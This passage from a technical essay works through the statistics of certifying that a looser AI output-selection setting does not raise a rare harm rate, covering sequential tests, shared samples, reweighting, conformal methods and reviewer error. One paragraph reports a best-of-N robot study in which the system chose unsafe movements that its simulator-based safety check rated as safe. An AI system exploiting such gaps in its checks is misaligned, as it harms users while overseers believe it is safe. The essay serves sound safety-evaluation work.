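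*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a more recent review of 210 safety benchmarks, finds that 79% of them reduce safety to a pass or fail rate. It criticises them for treating the observed frequency as a well-calibrated probability and for ignoring how severe each failure is.

Card and colleagues also warn that a small study that finds a significant difference tends to exaggerate its size. Suppose reviewers read 5,300 outputs per arm in the running example and find eight harmful ones in all, the expected number. The result is significant only if at least seven of the eight come from the top 1% setting. This happens about 20% of the time, and when it does, the top 1% setting looks at least seven times as harmful as the other, although it is actually twice as harmful.

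### Showing that the looser setting is not much worse

Developers who want to loosen a setting usually hope to find no difference in harm rates, but a test for a difference can't show that there is none. The test assumes that the two rates are equal and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, explains that a p-value can be evidence against the assumption but never for it.

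Suppose reviewers read 37,000 outputs from each setting and find 20 harmful ones in the top 2% and 28 in the top 1%. If the settings were equally harmful, a split at least this unfavourable to the top 1% would occur about 16% of the time, so the difference isn't significant. But the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the top 1%'s harm rate to the top 2%'s runs from about 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are compatible with both no change and a doubling.

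Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies from the 1990s that set out to show, or concluded, that two treatments were equivalent. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test had found no significant difference.

If a non-significant result counts as a pass, the easiest way to pass is to collect very little data. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Replication of null results* about replication projects that counted two non-significant results as a success. In the running example, with 1,000 judgments per arm, a rule that approved the top 1% setting unless reviewers found a significant increase would approve it more than 99% of the time.

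A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developers choose a margin m, the largest increase in the harm rate that they would accept. The test then assumes that the looser setting is worse by at least m, and the data have to contradict that:

assumption to disprove: p₂ − p₁ ≥ m.

With too little data, the looser setting releases models it should block. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) compares the two kinds of rule in a simulated model upgrade. The new model was better on 31 of 32 task categories and worse on the other by 0.022, slightly more than the margin of 0.02. With 512 observations per category, a rule that released the model unless it detected harm released it in 99.7% of trials. A rule that required an exact non-inferiority test to succeed in every category released it in 2.6%. A violation this close to the margin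 is hard for any test to detect, which makes the stricter rule look better by comparison, but the choice of rule also matters most in such cases. The stricter rule also rejects safe models more often as the number of categories grows.

For two settings with the same true harm rate p, a simple approximation to the number of judgments per arm is

n = (A + B)² · 2p(1 − p) / m².

If both rates are 0.0005 and the margin is also 0.0005, this comes to about 25,000. The score test, the default in Marley-Zagar and colleagues' software, estimates the chance variation differently and needs about 28,000. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the required sample. If the top 1% setting really doubles the harm rate, the difference equals the margin and the setting has a 5% chance of passing.

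The margin has to suit the rarity of the harm. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tests whether the software wrapped around a language model changes its scores on safety benchmarks, and counts two results as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within 2 percentage points of zero. One kind of wrapper changed overall scores by a statistically significant amount that still counted as equivalent. The paper justifies this margin as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy, and it is reasonable for scores between 70% and 98%. But it would allow a harm rate of 0.0005 to rise to 0.0205, 41 times as high. *Interpreting Non-Inferiority Across Effect Scales* gives the general rule that a fixed margin permits a larger relative increase when the starting rate is lower.

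For rare harms, it is often clearer to set the margin as a ratio, and the sample size then follows directly from the number of harmful outputs needed. If the two rates are equal, reviewers need about 52 harmful outputs across both arms to rule out a doubling, nearly as many as they need to detect one. If both rates are 0.0005, that takes about 52,000 judgments per arm. This is more than the fixed margin requires because the limit now depends on the estimated rate for the top 2% setting. If that estimate is too low by chance, the highest rate allowed for the top 1% setting is too low as well.

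When cases are very scarce, a ratio margin can be stricter than it sounds. In the rotavirus trial, Heyse and colleagues expected only eight cases of the bowel blockage among 60,000 infants. The trial required that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two risks not extend above 10. With eight cases, the vaccine could pass only if no more than four were in vaccinated infants.

### Checking the results before the end

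A review of 74,000 outputs takes long enough that developers will want to check the results as they come in. If they run an ordinary test at each look and stop as soon as it is significant, every additional look increases the probability of a false alarm. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, five evenly spaced looks raise the false-alarm rate to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%.

Group sequential tests correct for this by using a stricter threshold at each look. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends Stuart Pocock's 1977 version, which uses the same threshold every time. With five looks, the threshold is about 1.6% instead of 5%. The test may need a sample up to about 23% larger than a single-look test would, but it often stops well before that.

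Arviv and colleagues tried their method on the records of 206 models that process images and text, and cut evaluation costs by 80% for users who could accept a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. Evaluators comparing rare harms can't expect similar savings, because 2.5 points is 50 times the gap between the two settings in the running example. The method also relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when an early look at 1,000 outputs per arm contains one or two harmful ones. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, notes that when two models are close, a sequential test may need almost the whole benchmark.

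The rotavirus trial had different rules for stopping on evidence of harm and stopping on evidence of safety. After each new case, a monitoring board checked how the cases were split between the groups, and could recommend stopping if the vaccine group had significantly more. The designers did not correct for these repeated looks, because they preferred a false alarm to a delay in detecting real harm. Since there were so few cases, in their simulations a trial of a harmless vaccine had only a 6% chance of being stopped. The trial could declare the vaccine acceptable only after 60,000 infants, and then after each further 10,000. It ended at about 70,000, whereas a fixed design would have needed about 85,000. The same asymmetry makes sense for a conservatism setting, where a false alarm means some lost performance for the developers but a false pass exposes users to harm.

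Some statisticians deny that looking early does any damage. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues for Bayesian stopping rules because a posterior probability depends only on the prior and the data, not on why the reviewers stopped. That is true of the posterior, but it doesn't keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, and with a handful of harmful outputs the posterior depends heavily on the prior. A team that has promised a particular false-alarm rate still needs a stopping rule that achieves it.

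Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for choosing between two specific possibilities. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. To apply it here, reviewers read outputs in pairs, one from each setting, and ignore every pair in which both are harmless or both are harmful. R-bloggers' *Sequential Analysis* (2015) points out that discarding these ties loses very little information when events are rare and makes the test almost independent of the underlying rates.

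Each remaining pair changes a running score. If the harmful output came from the top 1% setting, the score rises by ln((2/3)/(1/2)), or 0.288, because that result is more likely if the top 1% setting doubles the harm rate. If it came from the top 2% setting, the score falls by 0.405. The reviewers stop and report a doubling when the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77, and no doubling when it falls to ln(0.20/0.95), or −1.56. Ten harmful outputs in a row from the top 1% setting would be enough to report a doubling, and four in a row from the top 2% setting would be enough to report no doubling.

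The average length of the review, in harmful outputs, is the average final score divided by the average change per harmful output. If the top 1% setting is twice as harmful, this is 1.91/0.057, or about 34. If the settings are equally harmful, it is about 23. The actual averages are slightly higher because the score usually overshoots its limit. Whether the harm rates are 0.0005 and 0.001 or both 0.0005, the review takes about 22,000 to 23,000 judgments per arm on average, roughly 40% fewer than the fixed plan of 37,000.

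The saving is smaller if the truth lies between the two possibilities. When the looser setting is about 1.4 times as harmful as the other, the score on average neither rises nor falls, and the review takes an average of about 37 harmful outputs, or 31,000 judgments per arm. Individual reviews can need well over the 55 harmful outputs of the fixed plan, so a team with a limited budget should set a maximum before it starts and account for it when calculating the error rates.

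## Can one set of judgments serve several settings?

The plans so far compare the top 2% setting with the top 1% by drawing a separate sample for each. This wastes judgments, because the top 1% of baseline outputs is the higher-scoring half of the top 2%. If reviewers read 37,000 outputs from the top 2%, about 18,500 of them come from the top 1%, and the reviewers then read another 37,000 from the top 1%. They need far fewer judgments if they sample the parts that do not overlap.

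### Nested bands

Divide the top 2% into two bands of equal size: the top band, which is the best-scoring 1% of baseline outputs, and the lower band, which is the next 1%. Let a be the harm rate in the top band and b the harm rate in the lower band. The top 1% setting draws only from the top band, and the top 2% setting draws from each band half the time, so

r(1%) = a, r(2%) = (a + b)/2, and r(1%) − r(2%) = (a − b)/2.

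The difference between the settings is half the difference between the bands, and the settings are equally harmful exactly when the bands are. Reviewers can therefore compare the bands instead. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so this change alone cuts it to a quarter.

In the running example, all the harm lies in the top band, so a is 0.001 and b is zero. Five harmful outputs, the minimum for a significant result, are then enough. To have an 80% chance of finding at least five, reviewers must expect 6.7 of them. At 1 in 1,000, that takes about 6,700 judgments from the top band, and the test needs the same number from the lower band. The total is 13,400 judgments instead of 74,000. (The usual formula gives 6,200 per band, which is slightly too low because the normal approximation is poor with so few harmful outputs.)

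The saving is smaller when both bands contain harm. Chance variation is roughly proportional to the sum of the two rates in a comparison, which is (3a + b)/2 for separate samples and a + b for bands. Combining this with the wider gap, separate samples need

2(3a + b)/(a + b)

times as many judgments as bands do. The table keeps the harm rate of the top 2% setting at 1 in 2,000 and moves harm from the top band to the lower one.

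| Harm rate in the top band | Harm rate in the lower band | Top 1% setting compared with top 2% | Judgments per arm, separate samples | Judgments per band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 2 times as harmful | 37,000 | 6,700 |
| 0.00075 | 0.00025 | 1.5 times | 124,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 1.2 times | 680,000 | 155,000 |

As the bands become more alike, the reduction in judgments falls towards fourfold, and small differences still take many judgments to detect. If all the harm were in the lower band, using bands would halve the number of judgments needed to show that the top 1% is safer.

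The same judgments can also certify the top 2% setting. Equal samples from the two bands have the same mix as the top 2%, so the 13,400 judgments count as a sample from it. They certify a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 if at most 7 of the judged outputs are harmful, which has about a 64% chance of happening in the running example. To fill both bands, a computer must generate and score about 670,000 baseline outputs.

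Developers can extend this to a ladder of settings. The harm rate of any quantile setting is the average of the harm rates in its bands, weighted by their widths. For the top 4%, the top 1% and the next 1% each get a quarter of the weight, and the 2% below them gets half. The ladder is much less informative about looser settings that use only part of its top band. Of 6,700 judgments from the top 1%, only about 670 concern the top 0.1%, and if none of those is harmful, the upper bound for that setting is still 0.45%.

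### Best-of-N and defects at the very top

Best-of-N also depends only on how outputs rank, so one labelled pool can serve many values of N. Let u be the share of baseline outputs that a given output outscores, and let H(u) be the probability that an output at that rank is harmful. The harm rate of best-of-N is the average of H(u), with each rank weighted by its factor of N·u^(N−1):

∫₀¹ H(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

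Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, state this integral for average quality instead of harm and credit it to earlier work. At N = 64, nearly half the weight falls on the top 1% of ranks.

With a finite pool of K labelled outputs, the integral becomes a sum. If the outputs are numbered from lowest score to highest, the best of N random draws without replacement is number j when the other N − 1 draws all come from the j − 1 outputs below it. With four outputs and N = 2, there are six possible pairs. The best output is number 2 in one pair, number 3 in two and number 4 in three. If only number 4 is harmful, the estimated harm rate is 25% at N = 1, 50% at N = 2 and 100% at N = 4. Gui and colleagues show that this estimate is unbiased for every N up to K.

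Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, reused a pool in this way for robots. Their system proposed 75 movements at each decision, and a simulator predicted the result of each, with some errors in the object positions. The researchers saved all 75 and worked out which movement the system would have chosen from the first N after discarding those the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The system chose an unsafe movement that the simulator had predicted to be safe in 95 decisions at N = 5 and in 161 at N = 75. This increase is far below the fifteenfold rise that the N′/N bound allows, but safety checks based on the simulator's predictions could not have caught any of these choices.

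A pool says little about values of N larger than those it was built to cover. Gui and colleagues prove a lemma they call "invisible tails". Suppose two systems have the same harm rate at every rank except in the top fraction δ. Best-of-N returns an output from that fraction only if at least one of its N draws lands there, so the systems' harm rates differ by at most

1 − (1 − δ)^N, which is no more than N·δ.

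If every output in the top 1 in 1,000 is harmful and no others are, the harm rate is 1% at N = 10, 9.5% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000. The defect has its full effect only when N is near 1/δ. Gui and colleagues also prove that for a pool of any size, there is a system whose average quality looks almost the same up to the pool's size but falls back to a lower level at larger N. They advise developers never to extrapolate a rising quality curve beyond the pool.

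When harms are rare, a certification made at one N can fail at a larger N, well before N reaches 1/δ. Suppose that only the top 1 in 100,000 outputs is harmful. At N = 10 the harm rate is 1 in 10,000, and 2,995 judgments have a 74% chance of turning up no harm and so correctly certifying a tolerance of 1 in 1,000. But the harm rate reaches that tolerance at N = 100, and is ten times the tolerance at N = 1,000.

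Gui and colleagues also tested whether labels can show where to cap N. They used a public dataset with 32 answers per prompt from four language models on five kinds of task, and 13 reward models that score answers. For each of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, they split the prompts into two halves. In the first half, they compared the accuracy of the four top-scoring answers with the average accuracy of all 32. If the top answers were less accurate, they capped N at the value that had worked best in that half; otherwise they left it at 32. They then measured accuracy on the other half and repeated the test with the halves swapped.

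The top-scoring answers were worse than average in only six combinations, all on programming tasks. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. The cap raised accuracy on the unused half by 0.85 points across all 65 combinations and by 9.2 points in those six. A softer rule, which chooses at random but favours higher scores, did almost as well. The standard measure of a reward model, how often it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, predicted about as well where a cap would help.

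The experiment supports using one set of labels to choose a cap and another to check it, but it does not show that this method works for rare harms. Its failures lowered accuracy by several percentage points, and a computer could check the answers. It also averaged over the top four of 32 answers, which are the top eighth of the ranking, and a defect in the top 1 in 1,000 would hardly affect that average.

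### Reweighting judgments for a KL setting

KL settings have no neat bands, because changing β alters the probability of every output a little. Reviewers' judgments can still serve more than one setting if the developers give some of them more weight than others. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, analyse this technique. Suppose reviewers have judged n outputs from an old setting. The weight w of an output is its probability under the new setting divided by its probability under the old one. Then

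harm rate under the new setting = average, over outputs from the old setting, of w × (1 if harmful, 0 if not).

An output that the new setting makes three times as likely counts three times. The estimate is correct on average for any new setting, as long as the old setting can produce every harmful output that the new one can. Bands are a simple case of this. To reuse judgments of the top 2% for the top 1%, the developers give weight 2 to outputs in the top band and weight 0 to the others.

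When the KL penalty changes from β to β′, each answer's weight is proportional to exp(score/β′ − score/β). Developers usually do not know the constant of proportionality, so they divide the weighted harm by the total weight. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) use this reweighting to tune how strongly a system follows its score. They sample several answers per prompt from the baseline and label each one once, then search for the strength with the best reweighted average without collecting new labels.

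The method works well when the weights are similar in size. With scores between 0 and 1, moving from β = 1 to β = 0.5 makes the largest weight at most 2.7 times the smallest, but moving from β = 0.04 to β = 0.02 can make it 72 billion times the smallest.

A few weights of that size ruin the estimate. In the model by Dandapanthula and colleagues, a penalty with β = 0.04 raises the probability of a bad output from one in a million to about 21%, so each bad output has a weight of about 212,000. If reviewers judge 10,000 baseline outputs, there is a 99% chance that they find no bad ones and estimate a harm rate of zero. If they find one, the estimate is about 2,100%, which is impossible, when developers divide by the number of outputs, or 96% when they divide by the total weight. Dividing by the number of outputs gives the correct harm rate on average over many repeated reviews, but the estimate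 from each review is badly wrong.

Diagnostics based on the same sample do not help. When no bad output appears, the observed weights are all equal and the estimated variance is zero, so the review looks as good as it could be. For this reason, Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against relying on the sample variance.

They also show that when the logarithms of the weights stay close to their average, reweighting needs about exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the new distribution from the old one. If a new setting changes a 1,000-token answer by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the total divergence is 10 nats, and the estimate needs about 22,000 samples to be reliable.

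This figure can be far too low for rare events. Under a budget of 1 nat, a one-in-a-million harm can rise to 9.5%, yet the figure is only exp(1), or about 2.7. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a separate result for rare events, which restricts the new distribution to harmful outputs. If all harmful outputs have the same weight, the restricted distribution's divergence from the baseline is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, and the required sample is about a million.

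Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found that the estimate becomes accurate if and only if the sample size is large compared with a certain ratio. The ratio is the weight of a typical harmful output from the new setting divided by the new harm rate. In the example it is 212,000/0.21, or again about a million. The sample must also contain many harmful outputs, so reweighting does not remove the need to find them.

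When harmful outputs score well, reviewers can find more of them by judging outputs from a looser setting. Suppose they judge 10,000 outputs from the system with β = 0.04 instead of from the baseline. About 2,100 are harmful, and each gets a tiny weight in the estimate of the baseline's harm rate. That estimate would usually be within about 4% of the true rate, which is one in a million. In such cases it is therefore better to review outputs from the loosest setting being considered, without releasing them, and reweight the judgments for tighter settings.

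Reweighting judgments from the loose setting can fail if some harmful outputs score badly, because the loose setting rarely produces them. Drawing half the sample from each setting avoids the problem. An output's probability in the mixture is at least half its probability under either setting, so no weight is above 2. The developers need to calculate each output's probability under both settings, which is straightforward for a language model they control but may be impossible for one they use through a vendor.

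### Picking the loosest setting that passes

When one pool of judgments produces an estimate for every setting, choosing the loosest setting that looks safe favours those whose estimates are too low, as *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out. This bias arises even if each estimate is correct on average.

Suppose developers test ten settings, each on its own sample of 2,995 judgments, and approve any setting with no harmful outputs in its sample. If all ten have a harm rate just above the tolerance of 1 in 1,000, each has about a 5% chance of passing. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance that at least one of k independent tests wrongly passes as 1 − (1 − 0.05)^k, which is 40% for ten. When that happens, the developers report no observed harm for a setting whose sample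 would contain about three harmful outputs on average. If the settings share judgments, their errors tend to coincide and the chance of at least one wrong pass is usually lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

The simplest remedy is for the developers to choose a setting using the first set of judgments, then test only that setting on a new sample. This test needs 2,995 clean judgments, however many settings they considered in the first round.

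Alternatively, they can correct for the number of tests, as *ShiftGuard* did for its 315 rules. With ten settings, each must pass at a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5%, which takes 5,296 clean judgments. The correction is still valid when the settings share judgments.

Testing in a fixed order avoids the correction. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure that starts with the setting most likely to be safe and moves towards looser ones. The developers test each setting at the full 5% level and stop at the first failure, so they can approve an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the order passes. The chance of that is at most 5%. Any order is valid if the developers fix it before they look at the judgments, but a bad order may end the search early. The tests can share judgments, so the procedure suits both bands and pools. If several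 settings pass, the developers can choose the one that performs best without a further correction.

Testing settings in a fixed order still requires enough judgments at every step. For example, settings of 8%, 4%, 2% and 1% could have harm rates of 1 in 8,000, 1 in 4,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000 if all the harm is in the top 1%. With a separate sample of 2,995 judgments for each setting and no harm allowed, the first three have chances of 69%, 47% and 22% of passing. All three must pass for the search to approve the top 2%, so it has only a 7% chance of doing so, although that setting is safe. With 19,400 judgments and up to 12 harmful outputs allowed at each step, the chance rises to about 80%, because the two safer settings almost always pass.

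### Guarantees that hold on average

Another group of methods needs fewer judgments because it makes a weaker promise. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, uses labelled examples to set a threshold without assuming a particular probability distribution. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend it to other kinds of error, including harm. For a sample of n judgments with x harmful outputs, their rule accepts a setting if

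(x + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ tolerance.

The extra 1 comes from counting the next, unseen output as if it were harmful. With a tolerance of 0.001 and no harm found, the rule requires 999 judgments. The rule of three and its exact version require about three times as many (2,995 for the exact version).

| Harmful outputs found | Judgments needed, conformal rule | Judgments needed, 95% confidence | Chance that a setting with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 passes, conformal rule | Same chance, 95% confidence |
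|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 2,995 | 37% | 5% |
| up to 1 | 1,999 | 4,742 | 41% | 5% |
| up to 2 | 2,999 | 6,294 | 42% | 5% |

The conformal rule guarantees that the harm rate of the next output is within the tolerance on average, over all the samples the reviewers might have drawn. That average includes the reviews in which the setting fails and the developers use a safer one. Suppose the safer setting never causes harm and the new one has a harm rate of 0.002, twice the tolerance. With 999 judgments, the new setting has a 14% chance of passing, so the average harm rate is 0.14 × 0.002, or about 0.0003. That average is within the tolerance, but the developers still release the new setting in 14% of reviews. With 2,995 judgments, they would release it in 0.25% of reviews.

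A guarantee that holds on average is reasonable for a company that calibrates hundreds of separate systems and cares about the total harm. For a single system with many users, a guarantee with 95% confidence is more useful, because the developers review once and the result affects every user.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the conformal rule to an agent that operates a phone. A second model scores the risk of every action the agent proposes, and the agent carries out only those that score below a threshold. One set of labelled actions serves every threshold, because a higher threshold can only add to the harmful actions that get through. The paper says a budget of 1% means that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. But its formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the agent does not carry out. If the agent carries out half of the proposed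 actions, up to 2% of the actions it carries out could be harmful.

The rule relies on the harm rate moving in only one direction as the setting changes. A conservatism setting lacks this property, because changing it changes which outputs the system produces, and the harm rate can rise or fall. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this property, their rule can exceed the tolerance by almost any amount.

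### Conformal policy control

Prinster and colleagues designed their method for this case. It starts with a safe policy (a system whose harm rate is already within the tolerance) and a second system that developers have optimised for the score. The method determines how far to move from the first to the second.

1. Reviewers label a sample of outputs from the safe system.
2. For each output, the developers calculate how many times likelier the optimised system makes it.
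3. They choose a series of caps on that ratio. For a cap c, the blended system gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of two numbers: its probability under the optimised system, and c times its probability under the safe one. A very small cap reproduces the safe system, and a very large one reproduces the optimised system.
4. For each cap, they reweight the labels to estimate the blended system's harm rate. They add one imaginary harmful output with the largest weight that the next output could have.
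5. They start with the smallest cap and increase it until the estimate exceeds the tolerance, then keep the last cap that passed.
6. To run the blended system, they can draw an output from the optimised system and accept it with probability c divided by the ratio from step 2, or always if the ratio is below c. If they reject it, they draw again.

After each round, reviewers can label the new outputs, and the developers can repeat the process with a further optimised system. People supply only the labels, because the developers caused the change in probabilities and can calculate it exactly.

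Because of the imaginary output, a looser cap requires more judgments. The weights of the labelled outputs average about 1, so if the largest possible weight is w and the reviewers find no harm in n outputs, the estimate is about w/(n + w). A tolerance of 0.001 therefore requires about 999 × w clean judgments, which is about 2,000 if the new system makes some outputs twice as likely and about 10,000 if it makes some ten times as likely.

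The guarantee also has a margin of error. For harm that either occurs or does not, and a tolerance below one half, the average harm rate is at most

tolerance + (1 − tolerance) × ε,

where ε is a bound on the average relative change in the chosen cap when one labelled output changes. With a tolerance of 20% and ε of 0.01, the limit rises only to 20.8%. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the same ε raises it to 1.1%, eleven times the tolerance. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

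Prinster and colleagues ran three main experiments. The first filtered false claims from a language model's answers to medical questions rather than changing a system's outputs. It used a related rule that also searches from the safe end. The share of false claims stayed within every target, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test did, often many more. Some of that gap arises because Learn then Test guarantees its results with higher confidence.

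In the second experiment, a program chose which data points to learn from, and some choices broke a rule the researchers had set. The method kept violations at the 20% target on three datasets while the program's predictions improved. In some cases, the predictions were better than they were without the limit.

The third used a small language model to search for sequences in an artificial test that resembles protein design problems. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals were soon invalid. With tolerances above 60%, the search found slightly better sequences than with no limit, probably because it wasted fewer attempts on invalid ones.

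These results are good evidence that the method can keep a system's failure rate within a chosen limit when failures are common. The tolerances in the last two experiments were at least 200 times the running example's 1 in 1,000, and none of the experiments tested a harm that reviewers would see only a few times in thousands of outputs.

The requirement for a safe starting system is also harder to meet when harms are rare. Prinster and colleagues argue that it is mild because any existing system will do if its harm rate is within the tolerance. Developers may know from experience that a system meets a tolerance of 20%. If the tolerance is 1 in 1,000, they need at least 2,995 clean judgments to be 95% confident that the system meets it before they can use the method.

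## How much do reviewers' mistakes add to the sample?

The sample sizes so far assume that reviewers label every output correctly. When harm is rare, false alarms increase the required sample far more than misses do. The calculations below assume a reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, although measured rates vary widely between tasks.

### From the harm rate to the flagged rate

Developers see only the share of outputs that reviewers flag. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive this share for medical tests, and the same reasoning works for outputs. A flagged output is either a harmful one that the reviewer caught or a harmless one that the reviewer flagged by mistake. If p is the harm rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the flagged rate is

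f = Se·p + (1 − Sp)·(1 − p).

The flagged rate is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999, or 1.079%, for the top 1% setting and 0.8 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.9995, or 1.040%, for the top 2%. The harm rate is twice as high at the top 1% setting, but the flagged rate is less than 4% higher because nearly all the flags are false alarms. Only about 7% of the flagged outputs from the top 1% are harmful, and about 4% of those from the top 2%.

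Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, give the standard medical example. If 1% of people have a disease and a test is 95% accurate, then among 1,000 people it detects 9.5 cases and wrongly flags 49.5 healthy people, so only 16% of those who test positive are ill. If harm is ten times rarer, at 1 in 1,000 outputs, and reviewers catch 80% of harmful outputs (sensitivity), they must correctly clear more than 99.92% of harmless ones (specificity) for most flagged outputs to be harmful.

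Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

For the top 1%, this is 0.00079/0.79, which is 0.001, the true harm rate. The correction removes the bias but leaves the estimate imprecise. If the developers know both error rates exactly, the variance of the corrected estimate is

f(1 − f) / [n·(Se + Sp − 1)²].

With 37,000 judgments of the top 1%, the standard error is 0.00068, compared with 0.00016 if reviewers made no mistakes. For the top 2%, the corrected harm rate would be negative about 23% of the time. If Se equals 1 − Sp, reviewers flag harmful and harmless outputs equally often, so no sample is large enough.

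### How many more judgments a comparison needs

To plan a comparison, developers can put the two flagged rates into the earlier sample-size formula in place of the harm rates. The gap between the settings shrinks from 0.0005 to 0.000395, and the chance variation grows about fourteenfold. Together, these raise the required sample from about 37,000 to about 830,000 judgments per arm. With only 37,000 per arm, the power to detect the doubling would be 13% instead of 80%.

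| Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged rate, top 2% | Flagged rate, top 1% | Judgments per arm, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.050% | 0.100% | 37,000 |
| 80% | 100% | 0.040% | 0.080% | 46,000 |
| 100% | 99% | 1.050% | 1.099% | 536,000 |
| 80% | 99% | 1.040% | 1.079% | 830,000 |
| 80% | 99.9% | 0.140% | 0.180% | 124,000 |
| 80% | 99.99% | 0.050% | 0.090% | 54,000 |

Edwards, Haynes and colleagues (2005), in *Power and sample size calculations in the presence of phenotype errors*, measure the effect of an error as the percentage increase in sample size for each percentage point of misclassification. In the running example, lowering perfect reviewers' sensitivity by one percentage point increases the required sample by about 1%, while lowering their specificity by one point increases it by about 1,350%.

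Published figures from ordinary clinical trials are a poor guide here because those trials count common outcomes. *Stroke aetiological classification reliability and effect on trial sample size* finds that, in a planned stroke trial, misclassifying 5% of strokes by cause raises the required sample from 392 patients to 444, and misclassifying 20% raises it to 663. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* considers a trial of 2,512 patients in which about a third have the outcome. The smallest difference the trial could detect is 5.4 percentage points with perfect classification, and still less than 10 points with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Detecting a 5.4-point difference with those error rates would take about three times as many patients. In the running example, the same error rates would multiply the sample by about 600, to 22 million judgments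 per arm.

Sampling the two non-overlapping bands instead of the two settings still helps, because it doubles the gap. With 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it reduces the requirement from 830,000 judgments per arm to about 204,000 per band.

### Re-examining every flagged output

The number of judgments needed falls much further if a second reviewer checks every flagged output and it counts as harmful only when both reviewers flag it. If the second reviewer also wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, independently of the first, both will wrongly flag only 1 in 10,000, so the combined specificity is 99.99%. If sensitivity stays at 80%, the comparison needs about 54,000 judgments per arm.

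The second reading adds little work because few outputs need it. Reviewers flag about 1.06% of the 108,000 outputs in the two arms, so about 1,100 need a second reading. The whole review takes about 109,000 judgments instead of 1.66 million.

Medical researchers do the same with blood samples. In *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood*, Ng, Goldgof and colleagues (2020) tested 1,000 people who had given blood in the San Francisco Bay Area in March 2020 and found coronavirus antibodies in four. When they ran two other tests on those four samples, both were negative for three of them, and the estimated share of donors with antibodies fell from 0.4% to 0.1%.

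A second review usually lowers sensitivity, because the second reviewer can clear an output that really is harmful. USDA APHIS, the US agriculture department's animal health service, warns designers of disease surveys about this and tells them to use the sensitivity of the whole procedure when they calculate the sample size. If the second reviewer also catches only 80% of harmful outputs, the combined sensitivity is 64% and the comparison needs about 70,000 judgments per arm. If the second reviewer catches 95%, it needs about 57,000. Only about one output in a hundred reaches this stage, so developers can usually have an expert read those outputs slowly.

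The calculation also depends on the two reviewers making mistakes independently. Many false alarms probably involve borderline outputs, which would mislead the second reviewer too. If the second reviewer upheld half of the false alarms, the combined specificity would be only 99.5%, and the comparison would need about 435,000 judgments per arm. A second reviewer who uses different evidence, as Ng and colleagues did with their follow-up tests, is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

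### What a clean sample proves when reviewers miss harm

Missed harms weaken the rule of three. If the harm rate is p, reviewers flag a harmful output with probability Se·p on each draw, so the chance that they find nothing in n outputs is (1 − Se·p)^n. Vets use this formula to judge whether a herd is free of disease, and it appears in AusVet's *Important formulae for surveillance*. Setting it equal to 5% gives an upper bound of about

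p = 3/(n × Se).

If a reviewer misses 30% of harmful outputs, the upper bound on the harm rate rises from 3/n to about 4.3/n. For a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the number of clean judgments needed rises from 2,995 to 4,279. With two reviewers in sequence, each catching 80% of the harmful outputs that reach them, the bound is 4.7/n.

Developers who have only an estimate of the sensitivity should use a low figure for it. If reviewers caught 16 out of 20 outputs known to be harmful, the estimate is 80%, but the one-sided 95% lower limit is about 60%, which gives a bound of 5/n. This bound combines two limits that can each be wrong 5% of the time, so its guaranteed confidence is 90%, not 95%.

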